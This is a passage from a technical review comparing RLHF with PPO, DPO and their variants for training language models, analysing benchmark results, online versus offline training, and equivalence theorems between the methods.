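Xu and colleagues reported larger advantages for PPO over DPO and presented a theorem about the policies that DPO can settle on. On the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF and on SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 expert comparisons labeled for helpfulness and safety, PPO's reward came from a model fitted to the preference labels. On the programming datasets APPS and CodeContest, it came from test cases, which are ground truth. Strictly speaking, only the dialogue and safety results concern learning from preference labels.

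The dialogue models were versions of Llama 2 7B, and the team scored them with a public reward model it had not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. The strength of the KL penalty does not explain PPO's lead over plain DPO, because PPO's worst score across the values the team tried was 0.629 and DPO's best was 0.611. The data mattered about as much as the algorithm. When PPO trained on only one subset of HH-RLHF, its score fell to 0.602, slightly below DPO's score on the whole set.

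Direct comparisons of the answers showed a smaller lead for PPO. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45 to 29. PPO had more training here, with five passes through the data to DPO's two.

The SafeRLHF results need more care because the figures in the main comparison match two runs with different inputs. PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% and a helpfulness score of 1.69, while DPO reached 95.8% and −2.86. (Helpfulness is relative to a published model called Beaver, which scores zero.) PPO trained on all the pairs, starting from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. DPO started from a version fine-tuned further on safe answers, and its training set left out every pair in which both answers were safe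 or both were unsafe. The paper's other tables allow a like-for-like comparison.

| Preference pairs | DPO: helpfulness, safety rate | PPO: helpfulness, safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| All, starting from the Alpaca model | −4.19, 55.4% | 1.69, 99.5% |
| All, starting from the safety-tuned model | −1.62, 71.8% | 4.47, 99.6% |
| Without pairs where both answers are unsafe | 2.46, 80.8% | 5.88, 92.6% |
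| Also without pairs where both are safe | −2.86, 95.8% | −8.04, 94.9% |

When both methods train on all the pairs, PPO's lead is far larger than the main comparison suggests. It is 44 points on the safety rate when both start from the same Alpaca model. On the most heavily filtered pairs, DPO does better on both measures. PPO's model there often declined to answer, which is always safe but never helpful. In the two filtered rows, DPO seems to have started from the safety-tuned model and PPO from the Alpaca one, so only the first two rows, which strongly favour PPO, are fully matched.

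### The PPO settings that changed the ranking

Before running these comparisons, Xu and colleagues looked for what makes PPO work well, and found three adjustments. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Larger batches, in this case 512 answers instead of 64, make each update less noisy. The third adjustment lets the reference model follow the policy slowly, as a moving average of its weights:

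$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta,$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. The KL penalty then holds the policy near its recent past, and the policy can end up further from the SFT model.

The table shows the results as the adjustments are added one at a time. The programming scores are the percentages of APPS problems solved by at least one of five generated programs, at three levels of difficulty. The programming model was Code Llama 34B.

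| Model | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, basic | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With large batches too | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

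The adjustments hardly mattered on dialogue, where basic PPO was already ahead of iterative DPO. On programming, they reversed the result. Without them, PPO did much worse than iterative DPO, and on the easiest problems it did less than half as well as the SFT model. A team that tested only basic PPO on programming could have published the opposite conclusion from the same data.

For iterative DPO, the team sampled five programs per problem and labelled them with the test cases, so both methods could use the same ground truth. But training and tuning differed. PPO trained for 16 epochs on the programming tasks, and the team picked the best checkpoint using validation problems. DPO trained for one epoch because performance got worse with more, and its hyperparameter search covered little beyond the batch size. The results also depended on model size, as PPO with the 7-billion-parameter Code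 Llama solved slightly fewer problems than the SFT model at every difficulty level.

The results are most lopsided on CodeContest. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and plain DPO none. Plain DPO was trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs and ended up writing meaningless fragments. Because that training run failed, PPO's lead over plain DPO is not a useful measure of how much better PPO is.

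The starting point explains some of these failures. On APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model, PPO averaged 15.1% and DPO 12.8% when the reference was the SFT model, a gap of 2.3 points. When the reference was the pretrained model, PPO averaged 13.8% but DPO fell to 0.24%, a gap of almost 14 points.

### Newer models

There were early signs that PPO's lead might not carry over. A researcher behind the Tülu 2 experiments wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post, that PPO had been less successful on other base models than on Llama 2. He also noted that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do.

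*Tulu 3* (2024), which covers the next model in the series, supports this. It compared methods on an early version of the model, using UltraFeedback as the training data throughout. The SFT model averaged 55.7, DPO 55.2, and PPO 54.5 or 55.5 depending on the KL coefficient, so neither method improved on the SFT model. A version of DPO that adjusts for answer length reached 57.3, but scored as low as 46.8 with other settings. Its top score is partly due to a larger search, since the developers tried six settings for it, two for PPO and one for plain DPO. Its scores also varied by more than ten points across settings, while PPO and plain DPO differed by less than one.

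Later in development, the *Tulu 3* team ran a more controlled test, training PPO's reward model on DPO's preference data and running PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO at every setting they tried. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought more work might have raised PPO's score. But PPO had already taken 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one for DPO, and they kept DPO for preference training.

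More recent evidence is more limited. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small open models with both methods and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks scored out of ten.

| Model | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 |
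| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.37 |

PPO did better on one model, DPO did better on another, and the two nearly tied on the third. But no run changed a model's score by more than 0.14 points, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference between the algorithms. The two methods also used different versions of UltraFeedback. These results don't overturn the earlier ones, but they don't support the claim that PPO is generally better.

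The advantage of online training has held up better, with either algorithm. Swamy and colleagues isolated it by comparing offline and online training with the same DPO loss. They trained offline DPO on human preferences between Reddit summaries. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to the same preferences, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, and used it to label fresh answers. The hyperparameters and the number of training steps were the same. Online DPO performed better, and it could also improve a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels.

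Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found the same on Llama 3.1 8B and also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. GRPO has no value model and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. For instruction following, all the methods used the same prompts and the same ready-made reward model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, offline DPO won 53.2% of the time, GRPO 75.2% and online DPO 83.1%. DPO did almost as well, at 81.6%, when the model that wrote the answers was updated only every ten steps.

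A comparison of only offline DPO and GRPO would have shown a 22-point lead for reinforcement learning, but online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, scored higher than GRPO. On competition-style mathematics problems with checkable answers, online DPO scored 58.7%, GRPO 58.1% and offline DPO 53.7%. On Arena-Hard, another instruction-following test, GRPO beat online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o was the judge, but lost by 55.0 to 60.1 when the judge was an older GPT-4.

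## Why a gap can remain when the labels are the same

If both methods start from the same weights, the data processing inequality implies that a reward model fitted to the shared labels adds no evidence about what people prefer. Yet policies trained online against such a reward model repeatedly outperform policies trained offline on the labels. If both methods have the same information, the gap has to come from how well each method uses it.

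### The conditions under which RLHF and DPO agree

Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under certain conditions, so the conditions are a list of places to look for the gap. Both methods maximize the same Bradley-Terry likelihood of the labels. RLHF searches over the scoring functions that a reward model can represent, while DPO searches over functions of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If these two sets of functions are the same, both searches find the same one, apart from a constant for each prompt:

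$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Putting this reward into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}).$$

The right-hand side is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$. Reinforcement learning on this reward model therefore ends at the policy that DPO finds directly. This holds for any number of labels, even if they cover few of the possible answers.

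The proof requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same scoring functions, that each optimization reaches its exact optimum, and that the policy network can represent the best policy. For simplicity, it also assumes that each optimum is unique. The first condition is more plausible than it sounds, because a reward model is usually the policy's network with a new final layer that outputs a single score.

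Uniqueness is harder to assume, since labels leave most possible answers unjudged. Xu and colleagues proved that, in this case, every policy PPO can reach from a set of labels also minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some policies that minimize the DPO loss. Their proof uses an example with three possible answers and a single label, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| Probability of | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
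|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is at its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, so DPO could put 90% of the probability on an answer that appears in no comparison. PPO cannot do this if the reference model never gives that answer, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

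However, the proof depends on the zero in the reference model's row. A language model gives every answer some probability, however small, and a reward model fitted to this one label could give $y_3$ any score. If that score were high enough, RLHF would move to $y_3$ too. The methods still differ in practice, because PPO applies its KL penalty to answers that the policy generates, which discourages drift towards unjudged answers, while DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset.

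Xu and colleagues showed this in a toy problem with eight prompts, eight answers and labels for only some of the pairs. The reward model and DPO both overrated some answers outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely and found the best policy.

### Does the reference model have to be good already?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, which concerns the reference model. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy finds the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the best policy has

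$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred answer scores one point higher, so that RLHF adds 10 to $\delta$. If $\delta$ is −12 for the reference model, it is −2 for the best policy, which still gives the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the preferred one. Yang and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO optimize the same objective only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair. They found that 45.5% of pairs violated this condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

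The theorem is weaker than it looks. According to an appendix to the paper, DPO's algebra works whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and the split arises because the DPO loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as $\delta$ grows, so its minimum lies at infinity, whereas RLHF's optimum is finite. But this would be equally true if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ were positive. The comparison also gives the two methods different information, since RLHF has the true reward and DPO has one label per pair. The scores of a reward model fitted to one label per pair would also move apart without limit.

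The difference disappears once the labels reflect how often people prefer each answer. If a share $p$ of raters prefer $y_w$, the expected DPO loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta}-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}),$$

and its minimum is where $\sigma(u)=p$. Under Bradley-Terry, $u$ then equals the true difference in reward, which is RLHF's solution for any reference model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, accordingly prove that the two methods perform equally well with unlimited data and sufficiently expressive models, with no such condition on the reference.

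The figure of 45.5% is also unreliable. The reward term averaged 0.20, while the reference model's $\delta$ had a standard deviation of 46.7. Because $\delta$ sums log probabilities over every token, a preferred answer can look heavily disfavoured merely because it is long. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an average reward term of 0.20 means an average lead of 0.02 points. Under Bradley-Terry, raters would pick the better answer 50.5% of the time at that lead, so the scores were probably not on the scale the formula requires.

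A bad reference model seems to hurt DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then trained it with DPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, respectively. A variant of DPO with an added margin, trained on the same pairs, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. They did not test PPO, so the results are evidence that DPO can get stuck near a bad reference model, but not that RLHF would avoid this problem.

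### The same loss, online and offline

A comparison of PPO with DPO changes the loss function as well as the source of the answers. In 2024, Tang and colleagues kept the loss fixed and changed only the source. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)} - m\right)^2\right],$$

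where $m$ is a fixed target. Unlike DPO, IPO penalizes the policy for separating the two answers by more than the target.

A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It relabelled four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and its preferences served as the ground truth. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training used a second, smaller preference model, fitted to the same pairs, to label new answers from the policy. The policies and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each.

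The team compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, a measure of how far training had moved them. At most distances, the online policies won more often against a fixed opponent, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Their lead was largest on summaries and helpfulness. Both kinds of policy improved at first, then got worse when they moved too far from the SFT model.

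Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online answers are more varied | Offline training on the online run's own data, shuffled | Little gain, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Comparison of accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
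| The loss relies too much on contrasts | Imitation of the better answer in each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

An online run trains on far more answers than the offline dataset contains, and this alone might explain its advantage. For the decisive test of this explanation, the shuffling test, the team saved all the data from an online run, including the prompts, both answers to each and the preference model's labels. A learner trained on these batches in their original order goes through the same updates as the online policy, and the team confirmed that it reaches the same result, apart from hardware noise. The team then trained learners offline on the same data in shuffled order. These learners had exactly the same prompts, answers and labels as the online policy, but on most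 datasets they did hardly better than learners trained on the ordinary offline data.

In the original order, each pair comes from the policy as it was at that point in training. After shuffling, a learner trains largely on answers that it would be unlikely to write at its current stage. Performance dropped only when the order became much more random, so the answers only need to be roughly current.

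Better answers did not help the offline learner either. For the second test in the table, the 11-billion-parameter model itself labelled the online policy's final answers, so the offline learner had true labels on new answers, which the online policy never had. The offline learner had more information by this measure but still did worse. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, from which the learner started.

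In the third test, the offline policies classified the labelled pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies were at about 50% or just below, even though the online policies produced better answers. Offline training also made the preferred answers less likely than at the start, and reduced the probability of the rejected answers even more. This lowers the loss, but the freed probability can go to any other answer, as in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example.

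The order of the data mattered most for small policies trained with a contrastive loss. When the policies instead imitated the better answer in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled learners also came closer to the online ones on two of the three tasks tested. The two preference scorers were not equally expressive, because the separate preference model read both answers together, whereas the policy scored each one separately. The matching condition in Swamy and colleagues' theorem therefore did not hold.

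### Checking an answer and writing one

Swamy and colleagues tried to meet that condition in their comparison of offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and the reward model was the same network with one extra linear layer. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. "Online" here means sampling one large batch from a fixed policy, without the continual refreshing that Tang and colleagues studied.

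The online version's win rate was still 10 to 12 points higher when both started from the SFT model, and the lead stayed about the same when the team trained both on smaller fractions of the labels. Several explanations fared badly in further tests:

- Online training might keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both versions used the same form of regularization, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to offline DPO closed only part of the gap.
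- Extra samples might make the optimization easier, even without new information. But nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO barely helped.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. To test this, the team trained every model on a narrow dataset of the SFT policy's own answers, with labels from GPT-4o. Online DPO from the SFT model now only roughly matched offline DPO, since it was relabelling the same kind of answers. But a round of online DPO still improved the finished offline policy, which this explanation would not predict.
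- Reward models might judge unfamiliar answers better. They did, but they were already better on held-out pairs of the familiar kind, which leaves the original question unanswered.

That last result is informative because the scorers started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. The separate reward model predicted held-out labels best, followed by a policy trained as a scorer without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each scorer was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

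Swamy and colleagues think the gap remains because checking an answer is often easier to learn than producing one. In their maze example, a model can recognize a good route by learning only that the route should reach the exit without crossing a wall. Walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every cell, and the model would need labels that settle each of those choices.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, even when they can represent complicated ones, so a reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few labels. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than the full set of policies that DPO has to search. Both methods use the same labels, so this advantage comes from the RLHF method itself, which adds a useful bias toward simple explanations of those labels.

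The explanation predicts that online training loses its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. The first of two tests used two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and training labels from GPT-4o. A further round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most.

The other test kept normal summaries but replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the answer. Checking a summary this way requires knowing the reference text, and a model that knows the text can write it out. Online DPO again brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

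Both results fit the prediction. The two-word test is weaker evidence, because it also leaves less room for any method to improve, and the paper reports no check for a ceiling effect there. Another prediction, that the gap should vanish with enough labels, remains untested. The lead of 10 to 12 points did not shrink with the data available, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarization would need far more labels than the dataset contains.

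### How many labels the detour can save

Shi and colleagues turned the same intuition into a theorem about sample size. Their task has only two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, with reward $r_1(a) + r_2(a,b)$. The first part of the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. A reward model can learn that simple function as it stands. The best policy must choose $a$ with probability

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(a)+v(a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad v(a) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\left[e^{r_2(a,b)/\beta}\right].$$

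The extra term $v(a)$ is the value of what is likely to follow. It depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities for what follows, so it can involve all $d$ features even though the reward is simple. DPO has to learn this more complicated function because it computes its score from the token probabilities.

With $n$ labels, the reward model's squared error can be as low as order $k\log d/n$, while no estimator for the DPO model can do better than order $d/n$. If $k = 10$ of $d = 1{,}000$ features matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so the reward model's error would be about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

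The low error requires an estimator restricted to $k$ features, and finding the best $k$ features is slow in general. For an efficient estimator, the paper proves only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies once $n$ is at least around $d^2$, which is a million labels in the example. With that many labels, the efficient estimator's guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's rate is 0.001. The theorem shows that a reward model can need fewer labels, but it doesn't establish this advantage for a method that people could readily run.

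Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They trained DPO models and separate reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. When labels were scarce, the separate reward models learned the preferences better than the DPO models did, on both types of preference tested.

The conditions of the equivalence theorem can fail when labels are scarce. They can also fail with unlimited labels if one of the models is too limited to represent what it has to learn. The better method then depends on which model is too limited.

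| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Result with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No, and both can express the same scoring functions | RLHF and offline DPO equal |
| No | No, and one can express more than the other | Either can win |

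RLHF is not the safer choice in general, because the errors of a small or badly trained reward model can outweigh the benefit of using one. In the fourth case, online DPO can beat both other methods, but the theory assumes that it can label its new answers with people's true preferences. RLHF has no such labels for the policy's answers, so online DPO's advantage does not hold at equal information.

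### Giving DPO the reward model and fresh answers

PPO uses a separate reward model and freshly generated answers, while plain DPO uses neither. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method based on a reward model, therefore accepts that beating plain DPO is not the final test. The fairest comparison for its method is PPO with the same reward model, prompts and budget for generating answers. Another way to even out the comparison is to give DPO a reward model and fresh answers too.

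The two additions may not be equally useful. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset contained the preference model's labels for many new answers, but most of the offline learners still did not catch up, so the labels alone were apparently not enough. Swamy and colleagues' single batch did help, and its answers came from the policy they then trained. Together, the two results suggest that a policy benefits from a reward model's labels mainly when the labeled answers are close to what it currently writes.

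Lanchantin and colleagues tested this more directly. In their experiments, even offline DPO used the reward model's labels, but all its answers came from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other versions of DPO updated the model that wrote the answers, at intervals ranging from every 100 training steps to every step. For mathematics, a program that checked the final answers replaced the reward model.

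| Method | Answering model refreshed | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 33.9% | 23.7% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 36.4% | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 39.3% | 35.1% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 39.4% | 31.4% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 39.6% | 32.9% | 62.8% |
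| GRPO | Every step | 38.8% | 33.6% | 59.1% |

On AlpacaEval, training on the reward model's labels for the starting model's answers raised the score by 7.4 points. Using answers from the current model throughout training added another 23.4 points, with the same reward model and prompts. On NuminaMath, a large set of competition problems, the two gains were 2.5 and 3.2 points. AMC23 is too small to rank the methods, with standard errors of four to seven points.

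In mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 steps worked about as well as refreshing them at every step, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling was harmless. Refreshing less often also makes training easier to organize, because many machines can write answers in parallel between refreshes.

GRPO had no consistent advantage over DPO when DPO was trained online on current answers. The two scored within a point of each other on NuminaMath. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge, online DPO scored 3.7 points higher than GRPO, and each score had a standard error of about 1.5.

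Xu and colleagues' results are less favourable to DPO. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 36 of 100 comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28, with 36 ties, a difference too small to show much. On SafeRLHF, the difference in helpfulness was much larger. Four rounds of iterative DPO, starting from the safety-tuned model, raised the safety rate from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9% after the last, about the same as PPO's 99.6% from the same starting model. But iterative DPO's helpfulness score only reached −2.96, while PPO's was 4.47.

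One possible reason is that iterative DPO generated new answers only between rounds, while PPO generated them throughout training. Xu and colleagues did not test generating answers more often in iterative DPO, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of stale answers from that of a weakness in the DPO loss.

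## Variants of DPO under one training recipe

DPO has many variants that learn from the same fixed preference pairs, without a reward model or newly generated answers. Comparisons between them can still be uneven, because the methods may start from different models or get different amounts of tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight methods the same starting model and a similar search over settings. DPO and its best-known alternatives then scored within a few points of each other. On some tasks, a larger gap remained between losses that compare the two answers and losses that treat each answer separately.

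### How the losses differ

Write $r(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so that DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta r(y_w) - \beta r(y_l))$. Let $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the average probability per token (a geometric mean) in an answer of $|y|$ tokens. Four alternatives are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{IPO:}\quad & \left(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\\
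\text{SimPO:}\quad & -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p(y_w) - \beta\log p(y_l) - \gamma\big)\\
\text{ORPO:}\quad & -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\tfrac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\tfrac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)\\
\text{APO-Zero:}\quad & -\sigma\big(\beta r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta r(y_l)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

IPO is the loss that Tang and colleagues used, with its target for the gap between the two answers written as $1/(2\beta)$.

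SimPO drops the reference model, scores each answer by its average log probability, and trains for a margin of at least $\gamma$ between the preferred and rejected answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) chose this score because it is close to what a model maximizes when it generates text. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average in only about half of their training pairs.

ORPO also has no reference model. The first term of its loss trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, as SFT does, and the second compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. For example, a per-token probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1.

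DPO, IPO, SimPO and the second term of ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between two scores. APO-Zero is pointwise, with a separate term for each answer. Suppose $\beta r$ is 3 for the preferred answer and 1 for the rejected one, and both then drop by 2. DPO's loss stays at 0.13, but APO-Zero's falls from −0.22 to −0.46. APO-Zero's loss therefore depends on the general level of the scores as well as the gap between them.

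### The missing SFT phase

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) deliberately left out the separate SFT phase in *ORPO*. When they fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers only, the rejected answers became more likely too. They concluded that adding a mild penalty on rejected answers to SFT would make a second phase unnecessary. They therefore compared ORPO, trained from a base model in one phase, with SFT followed by DPO.

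Some of those DPO baselines were very weak. On Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, DPO raised the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval from 48.4% to 50.6%, while ORPO reached 71.8%. On Llama 2 7B, the DPO model's output was too poor to evaluate. Ivison and colleagues later got clear gains from DPO on Llama 2 13B with the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, so the failure probably came from the set-up. Hong and colleagues also compared ORPO on Mistral 7B with Zephyr, a published model trained with SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored 11.3% and Zephyr 11.0%, each with a standard error of about one point. ORPO did as well with less data, but the starting models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

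Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the imitation term out of ORPO's loss and into a separate SFT phase. They did the same for ASFT, a pointwise method that uses the same odds as ORPO. This first test used Llama 3.1 8B, and the SFT phase used only the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, so the two-phase models saw no extra data. The AlpacaEval scores here and below are win rates adjusted for answer length.

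| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO, one phase | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| ORPO after SFT, imitation term kept | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| ORPO after SFT, imitation term removed | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| ASFT, one phase | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| ASFT after SFT, imitation term kept | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| ASFT after SFT, imitation term removed | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| DPO after SFT | 23.4% | 17.5% |

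On AlpacaEval, one-phase ORPO scored 8.6 points below DPO, and the two-phase version scored 0.7 points above it. The SFT phase alone does not explain the improvement, since ORPO with its original loss did slightly worse after SFT than without it. More tuning does not explain it either, since the team tried 24 combinations of learning rate, $\lambda$ and number of epochs for the one-phase version, but only three learning rates for the preference phase of the two-phase version.

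One-phase ORPO did worse here than the two-phase version, even with two epochs of training, which gave it roughly the same budget. Two-phase ORPO is arguably a different method, because the single phase was ORPO's selling point, and that difference matters to someone choosing a low-compute recipe.

The other change was to multiply the log odds in ORPO and ASFT by a scaling parameter $\beta$, as DPO does with its score. The original methods correspond to $\beta = 1$. On AlpacaEval, tuning $\beta$ added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. A comparison at $\beta = 1$ would have made ASFT look useless for summarization because of a poorly chosen $\beta$.

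### Scores after tuning

In the main chat comparison, every method started from a model fine-tuned on UltraChat's 208,000 conversations, then trained it on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The summarization models trained on 73,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. For mathematics, Qwen 2.5 models trained on 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and were scored by their average on six tests with checkable answers. The team tried at least six values of $\beta$ per method, usually with four learning rates each. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

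| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
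| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The four pairwise methods are hard to tell apart. On AlpacaEval with the 8B model, their scores are within 1.5 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.8. SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points there and by 2.5 on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues had reported leads of up to 6.4 and 7.5 points on those benchmarks. The 6.4-point lead came from a different model, Mistral 7B, on which DPO scored 15.1% and SimPO 21.5%, so the newer comparison is not a strict replication.

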